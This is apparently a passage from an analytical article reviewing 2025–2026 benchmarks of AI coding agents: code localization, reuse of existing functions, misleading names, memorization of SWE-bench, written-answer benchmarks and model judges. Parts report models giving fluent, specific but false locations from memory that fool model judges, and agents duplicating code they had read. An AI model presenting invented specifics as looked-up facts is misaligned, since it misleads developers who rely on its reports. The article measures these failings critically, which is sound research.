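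Two results make the repair test harder to interpret. Strong agents had already solved each of these issues at least twice with the whole repository available, but the gold set alone was enough to fix only 59.7% of them. Either the gold sets leave out useful code or the blanked-out files made the work harder in some other way. OrcaLoca found only 13% of the gold files across the whole benchmark, but its answers still led to fixes for 45.3% of the 150 issues. Those 150 issues may have suited OrcaLoca unusually well, or the repair models may have memorized some of the fixes, which Zhang and colleagues suspect happened on the easier issues.

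The other half of The Decoder's claim, that agents "find the right file", is slightly overstated, because the general agents missed about a third of the gold files. But they nearly always put something useful near the top of the list, which is what a developer looking for a place to start reading needs most.

### Why ContextBench gives the opposite picture

In SWE-Explore, agents have decent precision and poor recall. *ContextBench*, from February 2026, reports the reverse. Its team asked each agent to declare, before submitting a fix, which code it had relied on. These are the scores by line for four models on a 500-issue subset, all using the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent:

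| Model | Recall | Precision | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

The paper concludes that all the models favour recall over precision. Its results support this for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other two models have higher precision than recall. All five agent programs tested with GPT-5 had higher recall than precision. The more elaborate programs mostly did no better than mini-SWE-agent at finding the right code.

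GPT-5's recall was 61% in ContextBench, while the newer GPT-5.4 had a recall of 15% in SWE-Explore with the same agent program. Differences between the benchmarks probably explain the gap, since it's very unlikely that OpenAI's models became four times worse at finding code in a few months. ContextBench's gold sets are less than a third as long as SWE-Explore's, and it set no limit on how much code an agent could declare. A recall figure for "AI coding agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which gold set it refers to and how long the answers could be.

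*ContextBench* also traces some individual failures. In one, an agent had to fix how the web framework Django handles time zones in databases. It searched for the name of a database function that only MySQL uses, so all the results were in the MySQL code. The SQLite and Oracle code had the same fault, and the agent had already seen those folders in a directory listing. It even reproduced the bug in SQLite before fixing it only in MySQL. Its edit implied that only the MySQL code had the fault, based on a single search term.

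In another case, an agent looked for the cause of a Django error about two models sharing a database table. It retrieved ten files, several of them from the folder that defines models, because the issue used words like "models" and "db_table". The error came from a separate file of validation checks, model_checks.py. Tracing error code E028 to where Django produces it would have led the agent to that file.

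### Older and newer scores

MULocBench has some of the lowest scores. In September 2025, the best combination of model and tool put every gold file among its first five guesses for 35.2% of issues, and the best file-level F1 score was 38.1%. For functions, the best result was 22.0%. Both models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small models from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what a developer would get in late 2026.

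MULocBench may stay difficult for longer. With Claude 3.5, the same two leading tools had scored over 80% at finding the right files on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python issues. MULocBench also includes questions about usage, problems that users caused themselves, and solutions in configuration files or other projects. When the team tested the models on the whole benchmark instead of just the Python code, the models never found the right place if it was in third-party software. The success measure is also strict, because a model with five guesses can't succeed on an issue whose fix touched six files.

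*RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports more recent figures on LocBench, which has 560 Python issues and takes its gold sets from fixes. The percentages below are of issues for which the first five guesses included all the gold files or functions. RepoNav is the team's own search tool, which groups results by file and shows what else each file contains.

| Published | Benchmark | Model and tool | Files | Functions |
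|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | MULocBench, Python code only | Claude 3.5 Haiku with LocAgent | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| September 2026 | LocBench | Qwen2.5-72B with a command line | 58.9% | 25.4% |
| September 2026 | LocBench | GLM-4.7 with a command line | 80.8% | 58.5% |
| September 2026 | LocBench | Gemini 3 Flash with a command line | 83.6% | 62.5% |
| September 2026 | LocBench | Gemini 3 Flash with RepoNav | 84.0% | 68.9% |

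Part of the rise from 35% to 84% is due to LocBench being the easier benchmark. Comparing models within LocBench is fairer, and the choice of model made a large difference there. None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026, which probably do better.

Training can make a small model competitive with a larger one at finding the right files. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for this task. In October 2026, they reported a file-level F1 score of 67% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 64% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that training. On a second benchmark covering seven other languages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led by 59% to 54%.

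Their search tool takes a description in ordinary language and ranks code by meaning, which helps with the vocabulary problem. Before any training, the small model found 57% of the gold files on SWE-bench Lite with this tool and 26% with plain text search. For functions, though, the trained model did better with text search (25% F1) than with this tool (10%). It had learned to pick files after very few searches, and a good guess about the file is often not enough to identify the function.

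Chai and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models. When an agent named the wrong function, it had reached the right file in 44% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. They attribute this to agents settling on the first prominent name they see, such as a public entry point, without looking at nearby code. In one case from GitPython, a library for working with repositories, a standard search returned mostly helper functions and missed the correct answer, Git.execute, which was in the same file. The Freemind answer "MindMapMapModel.save(File)" is an error of this kind.

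None of these scores can be converted directly into p. An issue counts as a failure if the five guesses miss any of the gold functions, even if the first guess was right, and it can count as a success when four of the five are wrong. Precision is the closer measure for a claim like "the bug is in this function", and recall is closer for "these are all the places". The LocBench results do suggest that a developer should be more suspicious of a function name than of a file name.

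### Never found, or found and not used

An agent can look in the right place and still fail to fix the issue. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues went through the logs of failed attempts and recorded how far each one got. These are the results for GPT-5 with a program called SWE-agent. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked set of Python issues, and PolyBench Verified also includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. "Most" means at least half of the gold files or functions.

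| How far the failed attempt got | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open most of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but didn't read most of the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited something else | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited most of the right functions and still failed | 68.1% | 31.2% |

When GPT-5 failed on SWE-bench Verified, the Python benchmark, it had usually already found the code, but on the multilingual benchmark about 60% of its failures came before it had read the right functions. The SWE-bench Verified results alone therefore don't show that finding code is a solved problem.

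The last row may also include some location errors. Kim and colleagues sorted 914 failures of that kind, from all seven of their models, and labelled 17.6% of them "wrong function in file". A failure counts toward the last row if the agent edited at least half of the right functions, so the agent could still have put the crucial change in the wrong one.

*ContextBench* also measures how much of the gold code an agent looked at but left out of its final declaration. This was 18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. Much of the low recall of the latter two came from discarding code they had already found. A log of the files an agent opened is therefore weak evidence that the agent took their contents into account.

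### Writing code that already exists

An agent that writes a new function acts as if the repository had nothing suitable. It rarely says so, so a reviewer usually has no claim to check. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this behaviour directly with RepoReuse, a benchmark published in September 2026.

One benchmark has 75 chains of five programming tasks, built on five Python libraries. Each task has a reference solution that calls functions already in the library and, from the second task on, functions from earlier tasks in the chain. The instructions never name the library functions, so the agent has to find them. It starts every task with no memory of the previous session, but the files it wrote are still there. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, each worked through all the chains with two agent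 programs, for a total of 3,000 task runs.

On average, the agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions on the first task and 35.4% on the fifth. (A function counted as read if the agent displayed at least one line of its body during that task.) Their use of library functions hardly changed. Averaged across the paper's eight combinations of model and program, they used 64.5% of the relevant functions on the first task and 61.2% on the fifth. The agents were evidently calling functions that they hadn't opened during that task. Ma and colleagues think they had picked up the calls from their own earlier code.

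So an agent with a low reading score may still know about a function, but it is relying on a name and an example instead of the code, which is risky if the function has a quirk that the example doesn't show. Even on the first task, when they read the most, the agents left about a third of the relevant library functions unused.

The agents could find functions they had written themselves, but they didn't always reuse them. The instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse, and every combination read at least 98.9% of the relevant ones. Reuse still fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth. In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within categories. On the next task it read that function in full, then rewrote the same logic in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines, and both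 versions passed all ten tests.

The share of chains containing duplicated logic rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. Ma and colleagues counted a function as duplicated if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions called by the original. The count includes copies of both library code and the agent's own code, so the 50.8% doesn't measure how often agents failed to find existing code.

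The rising share of chains with duplicates also isn't good evidence that agents get worse as a project grows, because a chain stays in the count once it contains a duplicate, so the share can only go up. If every task carried the same 13.8% chance of a first duplicate, the share after five tasks would be 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵, or about 52%, almost exactly the observed share. The agents' declining reuse of their own functions is better evidence. Either way, about half of these short projects ended up with two versions of the same logic, and a later fix to one version would leave the other wrong.

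Ma and colleagues also varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30.0% of its relevant earlier functions. It reused 67.8% when given a list of their names and what they do, but only 29.2% when given their complete source code instead. But the model explored less with the list, reading 35.1% of the relevant library functions, compared with 55.5% when it had no information. Ma and colleagues also encouraged reuse in the note with the list but not in the one with the source code, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the list itself.

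## Tests on code the model has not seen or cannot guess from names

Many benchmark scores come from well-known open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, and Epoch AI questions whether its results carry over to closed-source code. But people most need help with private and obscure codebases, because nobody has written tutorials or answered forum questions about them.

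A model may do well on a famous project because bug reports often name the faulty code, or because its training data included the project. Neither advantage is guaranteed on private code.

### Questions that give the answer away

One Freemind user might report that "doAutomaticSave throws an error", and another that "my map wasn't saved overnight". A text search for doAutomaticSave finds the right class, but the second report doesn't name anything in the code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, call finding code by such names the keyword shortcut. They found that over half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite mention a file, class or function name from the right answer. A newcomer asking where something happens usually doesn't know these names.

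Xu and colleagues say that existing tools did much worse once they stripped these names from the issues. Their main benchmark, KA-LogicQuery, replaces the issues with 25 questions about the structure of the code, each adapted to nine projects. One asks for every function that has more than 15 parameters and isn't called `__init__`. In the astronomy library Astropy, the answers are `convolve_fft` and `_verify_keywords`, and nothing in the question resembles either name.

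The table shows how often three existing tools found all the right files or functions. For SWE-bench Lite, all of these had to be among the tool's first five suggestions.

| Tool | Files, SWE-bench Lite | Files, KA-LogicQuery | Functions, SWE-bench Lite | Functions, KA-LogicQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweRank (large) | 96% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| Agentless with Claude 3.5 | 80% | 12% | 59% | 4% |
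| LocAgent with Claude 3.5 | 94% | 22% | 73% | 12% |

Missing keywords probably explain only part of this drop. An average SWE-bench Lite issue has 1.15 places to find, while a structural question can have many, and missing one counts as failure. LocAgent found at least one right function for 41% of the structural questions. These questions are also unusual, since someone looking for the code that handles automatic saving wouldn't start by counting parameters. A short script could answer many of them exactly. Xu and colleagues' tool, LogicLoc, works in a similar way by turning each question into a formal query, and it found all the right files for 68% of the questions.

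The models in the table date from 2024. The researchers made the answer key by hand-checking suggestions from agents running newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They presumably expected those agents to find most of the right places.

A smaller test used questions that had no matching code. The existing tools suggested locations anyway, while LogicLoc reported no match for over 70% of them. A tool that always suggests a location can't help a developer tell whether a feature is missing.

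### Names that point the wrong way

Misleading names can be worse than no names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took short pieces of code and changed only the names defined inside them, so the code still did the same thing. One version used placeholders such as func0 and var1, and another used names from an unrelated piece of code. They then asked models to choose between the correct description and a description of the code that had supplied the misleading names.

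| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Three of the models were almost as accurate when placeholders replaced the names, so they could evidently tell from the rest of the code which description was right. When the names were misleading, the same models picked the wrong description about a quarter of the time.

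In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was renamed even_odd_count, the model wrote code to count odd and even numbers, although the first line still calculated an average.

Shen and colleagues also tried warning the models that names might be unreliable and telling them to replace the names before answering. This helped but didn't close the gap. In a separate test, models had to infer a variable's data type from nearby code that determined it, and changing the variable's name made little difference. A misleading name therefore seems to have the most effect when a model has to say what code is for, as it does when it says where functionality is located.

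These tests used small snippets and older models, so the error rates probably don't apply to a current agent that can run code. But the problem hasn't entirely disappeared. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Keeping a wrong name doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the code, but it does leave that name in place for the next reader.

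### Naming the file without seeing the code

Memorization means a model reproduces something from its training data instead of working it out from the material it is given. A model that remembers a particular bug and its fix will get that benchmark question right, but the memory will help little with other questions. Remembering how Django arranges its files helps with any question about Django. Knowing how Python projects usually arrange their files also helps with private code, if that code follows the convention.

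In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked for the path of the file to fix. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file in the accepted fix. Because some issues mention file paths, the researchers also scored the models on only the issues that contained no paths or import statements.

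| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | Best model | Average, no paths in issue | Best model, no paths in issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% | 59% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 64% | 71% | 57% | 65% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 50% | 59% | 39% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 56% | 37% | 47% |
| Eleven C# projects | 25% | 36% | 12% | 25% |

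(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score for the other Python projects, but its chart shows 56%.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember specific SWE-bench issues and are biased towards the twelve SWE-bench projects. The drop from 67% to 50% on newer issues supports the first conclusion, although the newer issues may have been harder. The second conclusion looks weaker, because the models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from other popular projects such as NumPy and pandas.

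The C# projects are probably the closest example here of code the models didn't know well. The models still found a quarter of the files, but the change of language makes the comparison harder to interpret.

In another test, the researchers showed models only the code just before a change in the accepted fix. The models' continuations matched at least one changed block word for word in 12% to 32% of SWE-bench Verified issues, depending on the model. Some of those blocks may have been short enough to guess, but probably not all of them were.

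Later work found similar results. *SHERLOC* (2026) hid the repository from Qwen3-235B and removed all file and module paths from the issues, but the model's first guess still achieved 58% recall on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes this mainly to familiarity with famous libraries, since the model often inferred the file from error messages, function names and conventions. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) revealed issues to models a little at a time and had people look for details the models hadn't yet been told. Every model showed clear signs of remembering more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues. Each remembered parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the issues.

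### Disguising a famous project

A model that can recall an answer may also be able to work it out without recall. To test whether agents need recall, Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects and gave agents the same bugs to fix. They renamed files, classes and functions throughout, so Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite. They also reordered code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They reworded the issues but used the new names in them, so agents could still match keywords in an issue to names in the code.

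| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 issues with the most signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6 to 7 percentage points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2 points. The two models that the team analysed in detail used over 80% of their extra actions to find and understand code. In one Django case, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix.

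However, a name like LedgerSuite also describes database queries badly, so the drop could come from losing useful names rather than familiar ones. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by disguising 110 issues that people had filed after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This suggests that familiarity matters, but the test was small. If the disguise had reduced the number of issues solved by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only about five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Also, only the issues had to be new to the model, not the projects, and it may have known some of the projects well.

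The results are still fairly encouraging for private code. Most of the bugs that agents could fix in the familiar version were also fixable in the disguised one, but agents had to search much more. DeepSeek-v4-Flash searched the most and had the smallest drop in fixes, so letting agents search longer may help on unfamiliar code.

### Removing documentation and choosing obscure projects

A model may also remember documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) asked four models questions about ten SWE-bench projects with no repository, with the repository but no comments or documentation, and with the complete repository. An AI judge gave each answer a single score from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and specificity.

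| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 528 questions answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| The 132 "where" questions among them | 0.479 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| 100 questions written from documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Access to the code clearly helped, so the models weren't just relying on memorized information. Documentation helped very little on the first set of questions, which is unsurprising because the team had checked that they could be answered from the code alone. Only "where" questions had a statistically significant gain from documentation, and it was tiny.

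The code-only condition doesn't fully separate reasoning from recall, though. A model can still recall Django's documentation when the folder doesn't include it, and the code keeps its descriptive names.

A third of the score rewards naming specific files and functions, whether or not they are the right ones, so a score of 0.5 without a repository doesn't mean that half of the answer is true. On the documentation questions, without seeing any code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity but only 3.05 for accuracy. Exact file names in an answer are therefore poor evidence that a model looked anything up.

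*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses less famous projects instead. It has 260 questions about 26 Python repositories and excludes questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer well without seeing the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.3 out of 10 for correctness when answering from memory and 7.3 when it could explore the repository. The filter makes a large gap between these scores likely, so the result doesn't show how much exploring helps on a typical question.

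The judge's other scores are more worrying for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Without the repository, Claude's answers were much less likely to be right, but they still scored 8.1 for clarity and 8.7 for relevance, compared with 9.0 and 8.9 with the repository.

When models could explore, they scored consistently well on location questions but had more trouble explaining why code was designed a certain way. This is the best evidence here that agents can find things outside the most famous projects. But the 26 projects Lyu and colleagues used include seaborn, which is also in SWE-bench, and the popular video downloader yt-dlp. All 26 could have been in the models' training data. SWE-bench Pro includes commercial repositories, which is meant to reduce this problem, according to *A^2Agent* (2026).

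### When good names stop helping

Using names and documentation is legitimate, since people rely on them too. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, and others in which misleading cues gave them a false first impression. A private project with carefully chosen names gives a model much of the help it would get from a famous one, so scores on disguised code probably understate how well the model would do on such a project.

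Names and documentation become poor evidence of where functionality lives when they are out of date. A company may rename a feature in its menus but not in its code, so a search of the code for the new name finds nothing. A manual may describe a file that no longer implements the feature. Names can also mislead when code is duplicated, because two functions can have equally good names even though only one of them runs.

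Here is an invented example from a program that signs up new users:

```python
def validate_email(address):
    """Reject invalid addresses."""
    return address.strip().lower()

def create_account(form):
    email = validate_email(form["email"])
    if "@" not in email:
        raise ValueError("Invalid address")
    return {"email": email}
```

The function `validate_email` used to check for an @ sign. Someone moved the check to `create_account` without updating the name or description of `validate_email`, which now only removes spaces from the ends of an address and lowercases it.

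Suppose a developer asks where the program rejects an email address without an @ sign, and a model answers "validate_email". The function's name and description support the answer. A breakpoint seems to support it too, because the program runs validate_email during every sign-up. Calling the function by itself with "ann.example.com" is a better check. It returns the address without an error, so the rejection must happen somewhere else.

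A capable model that read both functions would probably notice this. The danger is greater when an agent sees only a list of function names, or copies a call from elsewhere without opening the function, as the agents in Ma and colleagues' study seem to have done. If the agent then used validate_email in a feature for importing contacts, the program would accept every address, and a test that imported only valid addresses would still pass.

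## Tests of written answers about a codebase

Developers who ask a model about code usually get a few paragraphs rather than a list of files. An answer about Freemind might read: "The MindMapMapModel constructor starts automatic saving. It reads the save interval from the settings. It then puts a task on a timer. When the timer fires, the task calls save(File)." The first three statements are true, but the last is false because the task calls saveInternal.

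A grader could reasonably give this answer 75%. It is as good as a perfect answer for a developer who wants to change the save interval, but a developer who wants to change how automatic saves work would edit the wrong method. The answer also omits saveInternal, so the grader has to decide whether an omission is as bad as an error. A program can compare a list of files with a gold set, but a person or another model has to read a written answer, because prose can express the same fact in many ways.

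### "Where" questions and other types

For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 77,100 issues from 12 popular Python projects and used a model to extract 127,415 questions about understanding the code from the longer issues. Two annotators sorted 1,000 of the questions by hand to develop a set of types, and GPT-5 classified the rest. More than a quarter were "where" questions.

The benchmark's 720 questions imitate these types, but a model wrote them from pieces of code in 15 projects. It was instructed to make each question as difficult as possible, and people screened the results. Experts revised the reference answers, which average 267 words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each answer with the reference and gave up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

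The scores below are averages for six models using an agent program called OpenHands.

| Type | Share of developers' questions | Score out of 100 | Hardest subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 13.3% | 65.8 | Exploring the architecture (61.8) |
| Where | 28.4% | 66.8 | Data and control flow (65.1) |
| How | 35.2% | 69.1 | System design (68.6) |
| Why | 23.1% | 69.8 | Performance (67.2) |

Answers to questions about where a feature is implemented scored 66.4, and answers to questions about where a name is defined or used scored 68.7. Peng and colleagues suggest that comments and documentation often explain why code is the way it is, while "what" and "where" questions require tracing logic across files.

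The differences are small, however. All six models did worse on "where" than on "why", but two of them did slightly better on "where" than on "how". Other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. In *Code-QA-Bench*, models scored about as well on "where" questions as on the other types, and Lyu and colleagues found that models handled location questions consistently well. It is too early to conclude that models are especially bad at saying where things are.

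A score of 66 also doesn't mean that two thirds of the locations were right. The best combination, GPT-5.1 with OpenHands, scored 70.8 overall, with 16.8 of 20 points for relevance but only 12.3 for correctness and 11.6 for completeness. Later tools have raised the totals somewhat. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search method that beat an existing agent program by up to 7 points with the same model.

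### False statements in otherwise useful answers

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) counted false statements separately. Its 15 questions came from reviewers' comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. For each question, the researchers wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should include and how many points to deduct for each error. Each rubric took an average of 12 hours, partly because the researchers wrote small test programs to confirm the right answers.

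One question asks whether using `at` instead of square brackets makes any difference in a piece of C++ code that looks up a value by its key. It does, because C++ doesn't allow square brackets for this lookup in a method marked `const`, which isn't supposed to change the object. In general, the two also behave differently when the key is missing, but this program never looks up a missing key, so an answer that treats missing keys as an important consideration is misleading and loses 2 of the 7 points.

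Twenty models answered every question three times, and three of the researchers graded all the answers by hand. The average score was 60%, and the best model, Grok 4, scored 69%. On average, models made false statements on 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 did so on 6 of the 15 questions, and OpenAI's o3, another of the top models, on 10. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each answered two questions completely correctly in all three attempts. No other model did this for more than one question, and most did it for none.

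Some models made fewer false statements by saying less. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were wrong on only 7 questions each, but lost most of their points for omissions. Questions about how the project's own code behaves had the lowest average score, 55%, compared with 64% for questions about libraries.

These results are a weak guide to current models. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and 15 questions is a small sample. If a model makes false statements on 9 of 15 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 32% to 84%. The questions also came with a file and line number, so they tested whether models could explain code more than whether they could find it.

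### Checklists and newer models

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, half of them from 2026, on 500 questions about 50 projects started in 2024 or later. The questions came from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to each project, and each had an answer that the project's maintainers or the person asking had accepted. A model turned each accepted answer into a checklist of one to four facts. Responses were scored out of 10, with 9 points for the facts on the checklist and 1 for clarity. All the models explored the repositories using the same agent program, Claude Code.

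| Model | Overall score | Points for facts | Clarity point earned | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 72.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 52.2% | 70.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-Max (lowest) | 27.3% | 26.1% | 39.3% | 5.6% |

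Yang and colleagues conclude that models are better at writing clearly than at being correct. The scores for clarity and facts aren't directly comparable, since an answer only has to be coherent and free of severe fabrications to get the clarity point. But GPT-5.4 had the highest clarity score and still missed over 40% of the points for facts, so clear writing is poor evidence that an answer is complete.

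The team also had a model sort the answers that scored below 60% by what had gone wrong. These are averages for GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model:

| Problem | Share of low-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| Found the code but misread it | 32.7% |
| Gave vague or incomplete details | 28.2% |
| Didn't find the relevant files | 18.9% |
| Proposed edits instead of explaining the code | 15.8% |
| Referred to something that doesn't exist | 3.7% |

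Each answer got only one label, so fabricated locations may have been more common than 3.7%. Even so, a developer who checks only that the cited files exist would probably miss most of these failures. Reading the cited code would catch more of them but wouldn't reveal a relevant file the answer left out.

A checklist based on one accepted answer can also be unfair. In one case, a user of the adk-python project asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs. The user was getting a Windows error because the program tried to create a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut that needs special permission. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting but got no credit, because the maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. GPT-5.2 answered the question as worded, and its mistake was to miss the cause of the error. Yang and colleagues instead blame it for rushing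 to edit code, but the maintainer's solution was also an edit.

SWE Atlas, a benchmark introduced by Raghavendra et al. (2026), is stricter. It has 124 expert-written questions about 11 codebases, and agents often have to run the software to answer them. According to *AgentRadio* (2026), each question has 12.3 required facts on average, and an answer passes only if it gets all of them right. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 45.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.3%. A later page, Mercor's *SWE Atlas*, lists a highest score of 52.7%. The highest score on Mercor's extended version, which has 50 more questions, is 40.0%.

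A model that fails about half the questions can still get most of the facts right. If it got each of 12.3 facts right independently with probability r, it would pass a question with probability r^12.3. For this to equal 52.7%, r would have to be about 95%. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Still, most statements in a failed answer may be correct, which makes the false ones harder to notice.

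### Asking agents what they believe as they explore

A final answer doesn't show what an agent believed along the way. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) interrupted agents after every three actions and asked them to write down their understanding of the codebase's structure. The agents had 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching, to explore a generated Python program of 27 to 30 modules. The files for individual processing steps had uninformative names like `mod_a.py`, but others, such as `config.py`, had descriptive names.

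Agents had to list which modules import, call, load or pass data to which others. About a third of these connections don't appear as import statements. The table below shows the final lists' scores, averaged over three programs. The script in the table uses no AI; it reads configuration files first and then follows imports.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 60% | 68% |
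| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| Simple script | 74% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 37% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 21% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 8% | 15% |

Nearly every connection Claude listed was real, but it missed half of the connections that exist. The limit on actions partly explains the omissions, since Claude opened only about 13 files. It can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's 8%, because that model opened almost as many files.

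No model listed more than 18% of the calls between modules. This was partly because a model got no credit if it named the function being called instead of just its file. Sapunov examined 40 of the connections marked as false in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and found that the model had invented only 2. Most of the others came from unclear instructions about what to report.

The agents also differed in how well they kept earlier findings in their reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct connection from one report to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 12 in a single step, and Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the last few modules it had looked at. The models may still have had access to the missing information, but a developer reading the latest report would not see it. A module's absence from an agent's summary is therefore only weak evidence that the module is irrelevant, even if the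 agent has read it.

Writing reports during the task can also help the agent. GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 score was 68% when its earlier reports stayed in view and 54% when it wrote only a final report. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score hardly changed.

Sapunov's framework can change a program partway through and check whether the agent updates its reported beliefs, but Sapunov has left those experiments for later. The existing results come from one run per model on each of three small programs, so the ranking of models could easily change.

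### Models as judges

Grading by hand is expensive, so most of these benchmarks use a model as the judge. Mohammed and colleagues tried a model judge and decided against it. The three human graders scored 0.991 on the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, while the model judge scored 0.709. Its scores were off by more than 20% in some cases.

Peng and colleagues had three software engineers grade GPT-5.1's answers from five different set-ups. The engineers and the judge ranked the set-ups in the same order, which supports using the judge to compare systems. It says little about whether the judge is right about any particular answer. The judge also saw less of a difference between answers from memory and answers based on the code:

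| GPT-5.1's correctness, out of 20 | Model judge | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the repository | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Exploring it with OpenHands | 12.3 | 13.9 |

This may be because plausible answers from memory fooled the judge more than they fooled the engineers, although both had the reference answer.

Specific file names could contribute to this. Zhang and colleagues defend giving points for them in *Code-QA-Bench* by calling concrete names the main evidence that an agent has explored the code. But in their own tests, models also named plenty of specifics without seeing any code. When models had access to the code, almost every answer got close to full marks for specificity, so the specificity score hardly helped to tell good answers from bad ones. That judge had been told to reward specifics. To find out whether judges reward file names without being told to, someone would have to add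 false ones to otherwise identical answers and compare the scores. None of these benchmarks did that.

A judge can also give the same answer different scores in different runs. Yang and colleagues describe an answer by Claude Opus 4.5 that got 50% in one run and 90% in another. In the first run, the judge treated a claim about a software feature as contradicting the reference answer, and in the second, it treated the claim as a helpful elaboration. With a checklist, the same answer got 70%, and the judge identified the same missing part in every run. Over five runs, checklists reduced the variation in three models' average scores by amounts ranging from about a quarter to more than half.

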